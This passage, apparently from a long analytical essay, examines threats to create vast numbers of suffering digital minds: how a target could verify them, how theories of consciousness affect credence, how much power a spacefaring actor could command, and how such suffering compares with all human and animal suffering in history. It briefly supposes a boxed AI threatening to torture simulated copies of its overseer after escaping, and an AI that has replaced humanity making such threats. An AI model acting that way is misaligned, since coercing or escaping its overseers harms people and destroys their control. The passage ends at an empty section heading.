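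Chandaria and colleagues set the indicators by hand to illustrate how the model behaves. With equal weight on all five levels, an optimist's reading of the evidence gives current language models a probability of 0.397, and a sceptic's reading gives 0.005. Moving most of the weight to behaviour and computation raises the optimist's result to 0.793, while moving it to living bodies and their surroundings lowers that result to 0.099. They stress that these numbers show how much the answer depends on its assumptions and do not measure a real range.

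The formula can also be used to estimate how far a threatener could convince a target with software alone. Suppose A writes a program that fully meets the behavioural and computational requirements and runs it on ordinary chips. If B puts equal weight on the five levels and thinks the other three requirements are unmet, B's probability is about two fifths. Better software won't raise it much further unless B accepts a simulated body in a simulated world as good enough. To convince B beyond that point, A needs different hardware or living victims.

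### What a target would have to check

A would usually create the victims only after B refuses, so B has to judge in advance whether A has a program that would suffer, whether A has enough hardware to run it at the claimed scale, and whether A would carry out the threat. If A does, anyone who wants to know what happened must also find out whether the program is running.

The hardware is probably the easiest part to check from a distance. Computers give off heat, so measuring A's waste heat puts an upper limit on how much computation it is doing. But the terawatt of heat from simulating a billion victims would look the same as a terawatt from simulating weather.

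B would need to see the program or a record of its operation to learn what the computers are doing, and the evidence B needs depends on B's theory of consciousness. If behaviour were sufficient, recorded conversations with the victims might be enough. A functionalist would want the code and the contents of the computer's memory. Someone who accepts IIT would want to examine the circuits, and would learn little from the code. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that on IIT even inactive elements count, so a log of everything the machine did would be incomplete evidence.

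The victims' testimony is weak evidence, because A can write a program that begs for mercy whether or not it feels anything. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected only a minority of unconscious AI systems to claim experience and only a minority of conscious ones to deny it. But they were forecasting ordinary AI development, whereas a threatener has every reason to produce false claims.

Even a functionalist may not be able to tell from the code whether a program would suffer. Kanai and Ma's condition concerns how the parts of a system respond when somebody disturbs them, and for a program as complicated as a brain, B might have to run it to find out. If the program can suffer, running it creates a victim, which is an exception to the rule that a successful threat hurts nobody. The harm could be small, though, because one mind in agony for a minute experiences about two millionths of a mind-year,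 compared with the trillion mind-years that A threatens.

After carrying out the threat, A could send others a complete record of one mind's computation so that they can check that each step follows from the previous one. On most computational views, A could hardly have produced such a record without running the mind, so a valid record would be good evidence that there was a victim. Anyone who checks the record by repeating the computation might create another victim.

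One record doesn't show how many minds A ran, and nobody could check a billion records. An observer could instead ask for a hundred chosen at random. If a tenth of the minds were fake, the chance that the sample would include no fakes is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. But A could wait for the observer's choice and then run only those hundred minds. The test works only if A had to commit to all billion records before the observer chose, or if the observer can watch the hardware while it runs.

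### Real victims or cheap fakes

The suffering is useful to A only for its effect on B or on later targets. If a program that replays recorded screams would persuade them just as well as a real mind, A would save energy by running the program instead. If nobody could ever find out whether A had carried out the threat, A would save even more by running nothing.

Suppose that A saves an amount *s* by running a fake, that the fake adds *q* to the probability of exposure, and that exposure would cost A an amount *L* in lost concessions from later targets. The fake pays only if

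s > q × L

If real victims would cost A one hundredth of what it stands to lose, a fake is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of exposure by less than one percentage point. Fakes are therefore attractive when real minds are expensive and inspection is poor. If mind-years become very cheap, the saving from faking them may be too small to justify even a slight risk.

Better inspection also makes suffering harder to fake. A program that convincingly behaves as if it suffers can fool an observer who sees only its behaviour. But if the observer can examine and disturb the program's internal states, A needs a program whose states respond like those of a suffering mind. If computational functionalism is true, a program that passes every such test may simply be a suffering mind, in which case A could not pass them all with a fake.

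A threat that convinces its target may not cause real suffering if the target's theory of consciousness is wrong. The threatener, A, has to satisfy the theory that the target, B, believes, and has no reason of its own to find out whether that theory is true. Suppose B is a functionalist but integrated information theory (IIT) is correct. A might spend a fortune on a billion faithful brain simulations that feel nothing, and both sides would believe an atrocity had taken place. If B accepted IIT but functionalism were correct, A would build special hardware to convince B, and the victims would probably still suffer because the hardware would also perform the right computations.

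Even if B examines a genuine program before refusing, A can then run a fake or nothing at all. An advance inspection leads to real victims only if A has bound itself to run the program B examined, for example by handing it to an automatic system that A can no longer change. Otherwise, A's main reason to create real victims is that later targets will check whether it did.

A target that ignores any threat without proof would deter threateners who can't supply it. But a threatener who can supply proof would be more likely to demonstrate real suffering, and to use real victims if the target refuses. The target might do better to refuse to inspect the proof as well, if the threatener knows in advance that it will not look.

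### What doubt does to the expected harm

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. If B has a credence of 10% that A's minds would suffer, the expected harm falls from a trillion mind-years to a hundred billion. A credence of 0.5%, close to the sceptic's result in Chandaria and colleagues' model, reduces the original trillion by a factor of 200. These reductions are modest compared with the uncertainty in the rest of the calculation. Estimates of the power needed per mind in the previous section, for instance, varied by a factor of a hundred million.

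However, a single credence can hide a connection between the factors, because the true theory of consciousness may also determine how much each victim costs. Suppose B gives 40% credence to computational functionalism, 30% to IIT and 30% to the view that consciousness requires biology. If A's budget buys a trillion mind-years on ordinary chips, the expected suffering is 400 billion mind-years. Hardware that also satisfied IIT would raise the probability of suffering to 70%. But if it cost ten times as much per mind, the same budget would buy only 100 billion mind-years, and the expected suffering would fall to 70 billion. A would get more leverage from ordinary chips, even though the victims would be less likely to suffer.

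Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that suffering on an astronomical scale would be so bad that reducing the risk matters greatly even if the probability is fairly low, as long as it isn't negligible. Others reject multiplying how bad an outcome would be by its probability, or at least object to acting on the result.

One reason is that the credence may not be very informative. The same evidence gives 0.793 or 0.099 depending on how someone weighs the theories, so an expected number of mind-years looks more precise than it is. This is a fair objection to quoting a single figure, but a weaker reason to think the risk is small, since even a probability of 0.099 leaves a very large expected number of mind-years.

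If the victims are all of one kind, a 10% credence that they suffer means a 10% chance that nearly all of them do and a 90% chance that none do, so adding more victims doesn't average out the risk. B would face a 90% chance of giving up territory for nothing. Someone who thinks it reasonable to avoid a probable loss, even when the expected outcome is worse, could refuse on those grounds. Shiller and colleagues mention a related danger, that giving consideration to systems that feel nothing can disadvantage people and animals who do.

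A target can also act on its uncertainty without multiplying its credence that simulated minds would suffer by the number of minds. *When Should We Protect AI?* ties specific duties of protection to thresholds and grades of evidence, so a system below a threshold would not trigger a duty just because it had many copies. A target that reasoned this way would be harder to extort with large numbers, but it would also be indifferent to a vast population of minds that fell just short of the threshold and did suffer. When the credence is far below 1%, the argument faces the wider problem of how to treat very small probabilities of vast harm.

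If B multiplies the number of minds by its credence that they would be conscious, its doubts may not protect the victims. A can offset a credence of 10% by threatening ten times as many minds, provided it has the hardware. If B still refuses, A carries out the threat and the minds turn out to be conscious, the harm will be ten times greater because of B's scepticism.

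## How much computing power one actor could command after expanding into space

At 1 kilowatt each, agent A's billion victims would need a terawatt. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts from all energy sources, so a threatener confined to Earth could run at most about 20 billion minds, and only by diverting all of that energy from other uses. The Sun gives off 19 trillion times as much power as humanity uses.

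| Source | Power | Minds at 1 kilowatt each | What an actor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's present energy use | 2 × 10^13 watts | 2 × 10^10 | Data centres in place of every other use |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 watts | 4 × 10^23 | Collectors all around it; decades, on optimistic assumptions |
| The Milky Way | about 10^37 watts | 10^34 | Collectors around every star; at least 150,000 years of travel at half the speed of light |
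| The reachable universe | about 4 × 10^46 watts | 4 × 10^43 | Probes to four billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light; billions of years |

These totals assume that the actor captures all the light and uses all of it to run minds. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, but most are much dimmer than the Sun, so its output is nearer 10^37 watts than 10^38. The last row draws on *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which calculates how many galaxies are still within reach. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and it carries the most distant galaxies away faster than any probe could follow. A probe launched now could reach any of about 116 million bright galaxies at half the speed of light, or 4.1 billion at 99% of it. The table assumes that each of these galaxies emits as much light as the Milky Way.

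The step from Earth to the Sun is the largest in the table and by far the quickest. To multiply its power by another thousand, an actor would have to reach other stars, and even the nearest is more than four light-years away.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong, who devised the case of Dave and the boxed AI, wrote the paper with Sandberg to sharpen the old puzzle of why no aliens have come here. They argue that a civilisation only somewhat more advanced than ours could start to settle the whole reachable universe. They assume that people will eventually be able to do deliberately anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and that machines can take over any human task. A project's size alone would then be no obstacle, because machines can build more machines.

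The scheme starts with a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of separate collectors orbiting a star. Most of the collecting area would be thin mirrors that focus sunlight on engines or solar cells. A sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit has an area of 4.2 × 10^22 square metres. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms, and half of that mass would be enough to cover the sphere with mirrors half a millimetre thick.

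Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, about 80 minutes of the Sun's entire output. Armstrong and Sandberg would get this energy from the solar collectors themselves, beginning with one square kilometre of panels on Mercury's surface, which receives about 9 gigawatts. They assume that a third of the energy survives conversion and transmission, and that a tenth of what is left goes into launching rock off the planet, which takes nine megajoules per kilogram. The first panels would then lift 34 kilograms a second. Half of this material is usable, so five years of digging gives nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors. If each five-year round multiplied the area by 700, six rounds would produce enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's fuller calculation allows five years to process the material and gives a total of 31 years and 85 days, with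 most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

To finish on that schedule, the collecting area has to double about every seven months, 55 times in a row. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double, according to *The industrial explosion*. But Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could double in weeks. The same essay says almost nobody has worked out how hard a Dyson swarm would be to build, even for very capable AI. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, whose author has rerun the Mercury model with other settings, expects a full swarm to take 20 to 60 years, probably using asteroids, but describes this range as a subjective opinion.

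### Waste heat, thinner mirrors and upkeep

The most serious published objection to the Mercury step is heat, because towards the end the scheme sends a large part of the Sun's output to one small planet. The blogger thequantummilkman calculates in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that the full output would heat the surface to about 97,000 kelvin. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvin, and Mercury's rock and iron at around 2,000, so growth would stall after about two decades. A planet held at 4,000 kelvin can radiate about 10^21 watts, and at that rate the dismantling would take about 50 years. At 2,000 kelvin it would take more than 800.

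This rules out the 31-year schedule but weakens the argument about threats much less. A swarm that stalled at 10^21 watts would still supply fifty million times the power humanity uses now, enough for 10^18 minds at 1 kilowatt each.

An actor could instead use mirrors a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which would need only about 3 × 10^20 kilograms of iron, plus whatever held them in shape. That is roughly a seventh of the mass of the asteroid belt, and thequantummilkman notes that asteroids shed heat more easily than one planet because they are spread out. Nobody has shown that such thin sheets would keep their shape.

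The computers may need more material than the mirrors. A third of the Sun's light, converted to electricity, could power about 1.3 × 10^23 one-kilowatt minds. Present AI servers weigh around 13 kilograms per kilowatt, so the hardware for that many minds would weigh about 1.7 × 10^24 kilograms, five times as much as Mercury. An actor would have to make much lighter computers or take apart a larger planet. Storage is a smaller problem. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that one gram of diamond, using two kinds of carbon atom as bits, could in theory store digital copies of the brains of everyone in Britain.

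A finished swarm needs constant upkeep. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) explains that its collectors must orbit at many different angles to catch light going in every direction, so their paths cross. Project Dyson's *How Long Does a Dyson Swarm Last?* (2026) reports a calculation by the astronomer Brian Lacki that collisions would grind an uncontrolled swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun to dust in 41,000 years. That limit matters to astronomers looking for the ruins of dead civilisations, but it would hardly constrain a threatener who maintains the swarm and wants to run victims for a thousand years.

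People on Earth might try to stop the project long before then. Project Dyson's *New Scientific Research Shapes Our Dyson Swarm Strategy* (2026) summarises a study by Ian Marius Peters, who found that a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 degrees. Whoever built one would need either the agreement of everyone on Earth or enough power to proceed without it.

### Probes to other galaxies

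Armstrong and Sandberg would use the swarm to launch machines that build copies of themselves from whatever they find. They assume the part that does the copying would weigh 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can build an oak. A 1980 design based on much more ordinary technology weighed 500 tonnes. Electromagnetic guns would fire the probes, so they would need to carry fuel only to slow down. Using nuclear fusion to slow a 30-gram machine from 80% of the speed of light would require a 15-tonne probe.

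"Eternity in Six Hours" estimates that sending two such probes to each of 762 million galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's output. With 500-tonne machines, the launch would take 11,400 years. On arrival, each machine would build its own swarm and send probes to the other stars in its galaxy, so two or three generations of probes would reach nearly every star.

Armstrong and Sandberg say the weakest parts of their design are the estimates of intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency. At 99% of the speed of light, a dust speck weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. If there were ten times as many large specks as they assume, it would be hard to get beyond the small group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. These estimates affect the row for the reachable universe but not the row for the Sun.

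### How many lives that could support

Published estimates of the number of future lives range from 10^14 to 10^58. Some count people on one planet, while others count digital minds across the universe. Some are also estimates of how many lives are possible, and others of how many to expect after accounting for the chance of failure.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies contains 10^13 stars, that a planet-sized computer at each star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and that a human mind needs 10^17 operations per second. The supercluster could then support 10^38 minds at once, so a century's delay in settling it would mean 10^38 fewer hundred-year lives.

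*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) first estimates that Earth alone could support 10^16 lives, assuming a population of a billion for a billion years and 100-year lives. For digital minds across the accessible universe, it gives at least 10^54 years of experience, which it equates with 10^71 operations. These last two figures do not seem to match, because at 10^17 operations per second, 10^71 operations would give 10^54 *seconds* of experience, or about 3 × 10^46 years.

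The best-known figure is from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He supposes that probes reach about 10^20 stars and surround each with a swarm. If the computers work close to the Landauer limit, each swarm performs 10^47 operations per second, and a typical star shines for 10^18 seconds. One emulated mind needs 10^18 operations per second, so a life of a hundred years takes roughly 10^27. The number of lives is then

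10^20 × 10^47 × 10^18 ÷ 10^27 = 10^58

Bostrom calls this a lower bound, given the stars he assumes are available. Chips in 2026 perform about a billion times fewer operations per joule than the computers he assumes, so using them would reduce the total to 10^49. A reader of the passage noted that waiting for the universe to cool before computing could allow up to 10^30 times more operations, but this would not help a threatener who wanted an answer sooner.

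*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) estimates the expected number of future lives rather than the number possible. If humanity never leaves Earth, 11 billion lives per century for a million years make about 10^14 lives. The Sun's total output is about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, so Newberry multiplies the Earth's population by two billion to get 20 quintillion people in the Solar System. Over an average of 2.5 billion years, that makes about 10^27 lives. After adding the galaxy, the affectable universe and digital people, and weighting every scenario by its probability, Newberry expects around 10^30 lives overall.

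### Reasons to doubt the large numbers

Bostrom's figure assumes that no other civilisation is using the stars. Armstrong and Sandberg's argument makes that puzzling, because at half the speed of light a civilisation in any of 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us if it had set out two billion years ago. Either such civilisations are extremely rare, or expansion is harder than it looks, or almost everyone who could expand chooses not to. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses the absence of visitors to sharply limit how common aggressively expanding civilisations can be. Robin Hanson instead argues in his "grabby aliens" theory that many are already expanding and that we will run into their borders, which would also give a threatener other civilisations to threaten. One reader of Bostrom's passage suggested dividing his figure by a thousand to allow for these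 neighbours, which would leave 10^55 lives.

Humanity may die out before it expands far into space. The philosopher David Thorstad has raised this objection to large estimates of the future's size, since a persistently high risk of extinction makes a long future very unlikely. Even a steady risk of 1% per century would leave about a three-in-ten-million chance of surviving the 150,000 years needed to cross the galaxy. Many people who quote the large estimates think today's risk is much higher than that, so they need a reason to expect it to fall almost to zero.

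The usual reply is that settlements around many stars would be hard to destroy all at once, so the danger would fall as expansion continued. Newberry adds that an early disaster can reduce the expected million years on Earth only to zero, while lasting safety could extend them to hundreds of millions, so a modest chance of safety outweighs a large chance of disaster. This is a good argument that the future is long on average, but it doesn't show that a long future is likely, and it depends on a probability of lasting safety that nobody knows how to estimate.

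Thorstad also objects to assuming that populations will grow until they use up the available resources. People in rich countries have fewer children, and their descendants might leave most of the galaxy empty. This is a strong objection to treating 10^58 as a forecast, but a weaker one to the extortion argument, because a threatener would create minds for leverage whether or not anyone wanted children. Extinction is also a weaker objection to the extortion argument, because an AI system that had replaced humanity could still build the swarm and make the threat. A threatener could do this within a few centuries of leaving Earth, so it wouldn't need to survive for millions of years.

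### One dominant power or several

A single actor might end up with all of these resources. According to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an actor could take lasting control on Earth through advanced AI, then in the Solar System through a Dyson swarm, and finally in the galaxy by reaching other stars first. The paper estimates that events on Earth will determine about 70% of the outcome and the swarm nearly all the rest.

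The argument that one actor could win at the swarm stage rests on how fast the swarm grows. In one model, the collecting area is about 80 times larger after four years. A rival who noticed the project only then would have to spend $40 billion to catch up with what began as a $500 million investment. The leader could also build closer to the Sun and shade the rival's collectors. Existing law allows each step, since American companies may own what they mine from asteroids.

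Readers of the essay doubted parts of this. One argued that every faction with self-replicating machines would start at once, so nobody would get a lead of several years. Another thought that growth on Earth might produce a winner before anyone built a swarm. A third noted that present space technology is far from being able to build a factory that runs itself in deep space, let alone a secret one.

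Armstrong and Sandberg give a different reason for one power to spread everywhere. A ruling group that feared dissidents might escape to distant galaxies might send "police probes" there first, even if it had no other use for those galaxies.

A sole ruler of the Sun or the galaxy would have more hardware than anyone else but no rival nearby to extort. It could threaten its own subjects, though it would usually have easier ways to make them obey. Threats on this scale need at least two powers that cannot simply overrule each other. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses threats as a danger of futures in which several groups bargain, and treats concentrated power as a separate danger.

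Dividing the resources among several powers reduces the largest possible threat, but the total is so large that this may not matter much. If a million powers shared the Milky Way equally, each would have 10^31 watts, the output of about 26,000 Suns. A power that devoted 1% of this to a threat could run 10^26 minds at 1 kilowatt each. Having more powers also creates more opportunities for threats, because *N* powers form *N* × (*N* − 1) pairs of a possible threatener and a possible target.

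Several powers might well coexist for a long time. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* includes a guess that attacking another star's swarm would take at least five times the resources needed to defend it, because the attacker has to send weapons across light-years while the defender repairs the damage on the spot. If that is right, a threatener has more reason to threaten victims it can create at home, where the target's defences can't protect them.

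### Early bargains and long distances

Groups on Earth could agree to divide the galaxies before anyone had left the Solar System, and Forethought imagines bargains of roughly this kind. It also argues that the timing matters, because people who are still fairly poor might be content with goods that a small part of the universe could supply, but once very rich they might want as much as they could get.

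An early bargain would also create an opportunity for extortion. A group expecting to receive a thousandth of the galaxies could threaten to fill some of them with suffering minds, much as the boxed AI might threaten to torture copies of Dave after escaping. The target would have to discount the threat for the chance that the group never reached those galaxies. If the target refused, the harm might come millions of years after everyone at the original negotiation had died, unless the group's successors or machines abandoned the plan.

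Once the powers have settled far apart, every exchange is slow. Suppose A and B are 100 light-years apart. A's demand takes 100 years to reach B, and B's refusal takes another 100 to reach A. If A then creates the victims, B sees the first evidence 300 years after A made the demand. Between opposite sides of the Milky Way, the same exchange takes about 300,000 years. B can inspect A's computers only as they were when the light left them, and A may have replaced them since.

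A could shorten the delay by placing the computers near B, where B could examine them but also attack them. No such arrangement helps between the most distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe will eventually carry them so far apart that no signal, including a demand, can pass between them.

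## The total compared with all suffering in history

"All of history" can mean the time people have existed or the half-billion years in which animals have been abundant in the seas. Those animals have lived more than a hundred billion times as many years in total as people have. Years of life are the right unit because the threatened suffering is measured in mind-years, and a person who lives to 75 has three times as long to suffer as one who dies at 25.

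### How long people have lived in total

The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives the usual figure for the number of people ever born, 117 billion. The Bureau multiplies estimated populations by assumed birth rates, although more than 99% of human existence has no demographic data. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* argues that the number is far too small. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) argues that it is too large and gives a median of 66 billion, with a range of 54 to 83 billion. The Bureau assumes that people lived about ten years on average for most of human history, but Random Lives found no stable population on record with lives that short.

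This dispute has little effect on the total years lived. A village of a hundred people adds a hundred person-years every year, whether its members die at an average age of 12 or 24. Shorter lives just mean more births are needed to keep the village the same size.

Fabiano and Clare (2023), in *The scope of human experience*, estimate 3.7 trillion person-years by multiplying the Bureau's birth estimates by life expectancies of around 25 to 35 years for most of the past. That is probably too high, because the Bureau assumed so many births only to offset much shorter lives. Using the life expectancy implied by the Bureau's model, they get 2.5 trillion. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The funnel of human experience* (2018) gives 1.65 trillion, and dividing the births in each of Random Lives' periods by the birth rate gives about 1.8 trillion. A baseline of 3 trillion (3 × 10^12) is therefore on the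 high side, which makes it harder for a threat to exceed the baseline.

### Adding the animals

Sotala and Gloor's definition of an s-risk refers to all suffering on Earth, so it includes every animal that can suffer. Farmed animals add little to the total. The Sentience Institute estimates that farms hold about 31 billion land animals and between 39 and 216 billion fish at any given time, while Welfare Footprint estimates 60 to 130 billion fish. Rethink Priorities cites an estimate of 230 billion farmed shrimp. If farms had held the highest of these numbers every year since 1970, the total would be about 27 trillion animal-years. The true figure is lower because farms held far fewer animals in 1970. Including older herds, at one farmed animal per person throughout history, would add another two or three trillion animal-years.

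DiGiovanni suggests that the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. That is believable if we count only people and their livestock. It is much harder to defend if we include wild animals, which are so numerous and have existed for so long.

Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there* collects estimates for most groups. It reproduces a table from *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), which lists about 10^15 fish, 10^11 wild birds, 10^20 marine arthropods (mostly small crustaceans) and 10^21 nematode worms. Fish outnumber other vertebrates so heavily that the vertebrate total is roughly the number of fish.

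Many sources give the number of insects as 10^18 or 10^19. Reducing Suffering traces this to a 1960 estimate by C. B. Williams, who extrapolated from soil samples at one research station in England. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) provides the best recent estimate, using data from about 500 sites. It also arrives at 10^19, within a factor of two, but more than 95% of these animals are mites and springtails, which are not insects. There are only about 5 × 10^16 ants.

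Nobody knows how many animals lived in the distant past. Live Science's *How many animals have ever existed on Earth?* offers 4.5 × 10^27, but it gets there by multiplying the number of all insects alive today by the number of insect species that ever existed, as if each species had as many members as all insects together. A simpler method is to assume that today's numbers held throughout:

| Group | Alive at once | Years | Total years of life |
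|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Up to 8 × 10^9 | About 200,000 | 3 × 10^12 |
| Farmed animals since 1970 | At most 5 × 10^11 | 56 | At most 3 × 10^13 |
| Wild vertebrates | 10^15 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Land arthropods | 10^19 | 4 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^27 |
| Marine arthropods | 10^20 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^28 |
| Nematodes | 10^21 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^29 |

The estimates in the wild-animal rows could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The bigger uncertainty is whether the last three rows belong in the table, since many people doubt that a mite or a worm with a few hundred neurons feels anything.

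### From years of life to suffering

A year of life is not a year of suffering. For each group, the amount of suffering is

N × T × w × f × I

where N is the number alive at once and T is the number of years. The moral weight w is how much one animal's suffering counts compared with a human's, f is the fraction of its life it spends suffering, and I is the intensity of that suffering relative to the same reference state as before, such as severe chronic pain. Taking the human total as 3 × 10^12 mind-years of suffering amounts to assuming that everyone who ever lived was in severe chronic pain from birth to death.

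The real fraction must be much lower, though nobody has measured it. As a rough guide, Fabiano and Clare estimate that women have spent between 137 million and 659 million years in labour, which is at most 0.018% of all human life. Agent A's billion victims would together spend longer than that in agony in one year. If people have spent a twentieth of their lives in the reference state, all human suffering comes to 1.5 × 10^11 mind-years. The trillion mind-years that A first threatened is nearly seven times as much, although it is only a third of the 3 × 10^12 baseline.

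The fraction may be higher for animals. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* reports that about three-quarters of farmed land animals live on factory farms. Reducing Suffering argues that small animals with many offspring spend more of their lives dying. A female dust mite lays 60 to 100 eggs, and if the population is stable, all but about two of her offspring die before they reproduce. A death that lasts a few minutes adds almost nothing to a count of animal-years, so anyone who thinks dying is the worst part of such a life should also count deaths.

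Moral weights change the animal totals far more. *The scale of animal agriculture* gives a pig a weight of 0.515, Rethink Priorities' estimate of the range between a pig's best and worst possible welfare, relative to a human's. At that weight, the billion or so pigs alive today count as about 500 million people. Few people would give a mite nearly that much weight. Reducing Suffering suggests weighting animals by the square root of brain size, as a compromise between weighting them all equally and weighting them by brain size, both of which it finds too extreme.

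A fruit fly has about 1/600,000 as many neurons as a person. If every land arthropod had as many neurons as a fly, which is an overestimate for mites, weighting by neurons would reduce their total from 4 × 10^27 to about 7 × 10^21 human-equivalent years. Weighting by the square root of the neuron count would give about 5 × 10^24. The choice of weighting therefore changes the total by a factor of up to 600,000, far more than the uncertainty about the number of arthropods.

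### Multiplying out the threat

A millionth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^20 watts, enough to run 3.8 × 10^17 minds at 1 kilowatt each. Together, they would experience as much as the human baseline in about four minutes, and about 130,000 times as much in a year.

This comparison assumes that digital minds can suffer as people do, that each needs about a kilowatt, and that the threatener has some industry in space. It doesn't require a finished Dyson swarm or travel to other stars, but a millionth of the Sun's output is still 19 million times the power humanity uses today.

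On Earth, a threatener with all 20 terawatts would need 150 years to match the human baseline, or seven and a half if people have suffered for only a twentieth of their lives. It could therefore exceed all *human* suffering without resources from space, but only by taking over the whole world's energy supply for years. A spacefaring power could finish before anyone noticed.

If the total includes wild animals, Earth's resources are no longer enough to match it. Matching the wild vertebrates on 20 terawatts would take 25 trillion years if each fish counted as much as a person. Doing so within a thousand years would be possible only if a year of a fish's life counted for less than one 25-billionth of a year of human life. With equal weights, a threatener using the Sun's whole output could match the vertebrates in 1.3 years and the land arthropods in about 10,500 years.

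The 10,500-year figure is misleadingly long because it assumes that the target gives a mite the same weight as a person, but that the threatener simulates only human minds. The threatener could simulate flies instead. If power use is proportional to the number of neurons, the power needed to simulate one human could simulate 600,000 flies, which cuts the time to about six days. Weighting by neurons gives the same six days with human victims, because it reduces the historical total by a factor of 600,000.

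In fact, if the threatener simulates the same kind of animal that makes up the baseline, the moral weight cancels out. The time it needs is

(years of life to match × watts per simulated animal) ÷ watts available

and w appears nowhere, as long as it isn't zero. If a simulated fly counts for less than a living one, the threatener needs proportionally more of them. The target's opinion of flies still determines how much it minds the threat, but it doesn't determine whether the threat would exceed the suffering of all the flies in history.

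A power that controlled a millionth of the Milky Way could exceed even the largest totals in the table. Using 1% of its share, it could run 10^26 human minds. These would match the historical total for land arthropods in 40 years and the total for nematodes in 5,000 years, even if each worm is given the same weight as a person.

### If the estimates are wrong by a thousand or a million

The result depends most on the power each mind needs, which could be far more than a kilowatt if suffering depends on fine biological detail. The following times show how long a threatener would need to match each baseline, with every animal counted as one mind and only human-sized minds as victims:

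| Power and baseline | 1 kilowatt per mind | 1 megawatt per mind | 1 gigawatt per mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's 20 terawatts, humans | 150 years | 150,000 years | 150 million years |
| A millionth of the Sun, humans | 4 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
| The Sun, wild vertebrates | 1.3 years | 1,300 years | 1.3 million years |
| The Sun, land arthropods | 10,500 years | 10.5 million years | 10.5 billion years |
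| The Milky Way, land arthropods | 13 seconds | 3.5 hours | 5 months |

All the entries assume perfect collection and conversion of energy. At one-third efficiency, the times would triple, which is a small change compared with the difference between the columns.

An error in moral weight works the same way. If a digital mind's suffering counts for a thousandth of a human's, the threatener needs a thousand times as many victims, which has the same effect as each one needing a thousand times as much power. An error in duration matters when someone may interrupt the threatener. At 1 kilowatt per mind, a millionth of the Sun's output would exceed the human baseline 130,000 times over in a year and 130 times over in about nine hours, but it would fall short in half a minute.

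With a millionth of the Sun's output for a year, the total would therefore still exceed the human baseline if the estimate were off by a factor of a thousand. An error of a factor of a million, or two separate errors of a factor of a thousand, would reduce it to about an eighth of the baseline. With the Sun's whole output, the threatener could be wrong by a factor of a thousand about power and by another thousand about moral weight, and still match the baseline in about four minutes. The claim about human suffering is thus very robust for an actor that controls a star, fairly robust for one with a millionth of a star's output, and fragile for one confined to Earth.

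The claim about all animal suffering is less secure. An actor with one star could match that total only if each digital mind takes modest power to run or the suffering of the smallest animals is given a low weight. If each mind takes a gigawatt and a mite's suffering counts as much as a person's, the Sun will burn out before the threatener has caused as much suffering as arthropods have experienced.

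The estimate could also be too low. If each mind needed only 10 watts, the low end of Carlsmith's range, minds running on Earth's energy would match the human baseline in a year and a half.

### Whether suffering adds up across minds

These totals treat a thousand people in pain for a year as equivalent to one person in pain for a thousand years. Some philosophers deny that pain can be added across people in this way. John Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine, because each person feels only their own pain.

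Someone can think that more suffering is worse without believing that any single mind feels the total. A doctor who treats two patients in agony rather than one needs only to think that each of them matters. But Taurek's challenge shows that the sum is a moral measure for ranking outcomes, and that someone can understand all the facts about the victims and still refuse to use it.

Much of the comparison holds without adding different pains together. If every digital victim suffers at least as badly as any person ever has, a millionth of the Sun's output for a year could produce more than 100,000 equally bad or worse victim-years for each year of human life so far. A person who won't trade many mild pains against one severe pain can still accept that the threatened outcome contains more suffering, because it contains more at or above every level of severity. They only have to agree that more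 victims are worse than fewer when the victims suffer equally.

The common intuition that no number of small pains outweighs torture makes the historical total easier to exceed. If only extreme suffering counts, the historical total excludes most of the suffering in human history and perhaps all of the mites' suffering. All of A's victims still count, because A designed them to be in agony.

Another possibility is that each additional victim adds less badness than the one before. DiGiovanni reports that people commonly hold a similar view about happy lives, but think that adding a miserable life to a miserable population is just as bad however large the population is. Even if badness grew more slowly than the number of victims, the threat would still be worse than history as long as every extra victim made things at least slightly worse, though it would not be 130,000 times worse. But if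 badness had a strict upper limit and human history had already reached it, nothing a threatener did could be worse.

Some people reject adding suffering across lives and judge an outcome by its worst-off individual. On this view, the number of victims doesn't matter, but the threat is hardly less alarming. A single digital mind running on one kilowatt and kept in agony for a thousand years would suffer far longer than any human has lived, so its suffering alone would count as worse than all the suffering in history.

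In practice, no one has a unit for comparing the intensity of suffering between minds. People can compare their descriptions of pain, but researchers have to infer a pig's welfare range from its behaviour and biology, and a mind designed from scratch might resemble neither a pig nor a person. The total in mind-years is therefore only as reliable as the judgement that the victims' agony is comparable to ours.

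### Whether identical copies count separately

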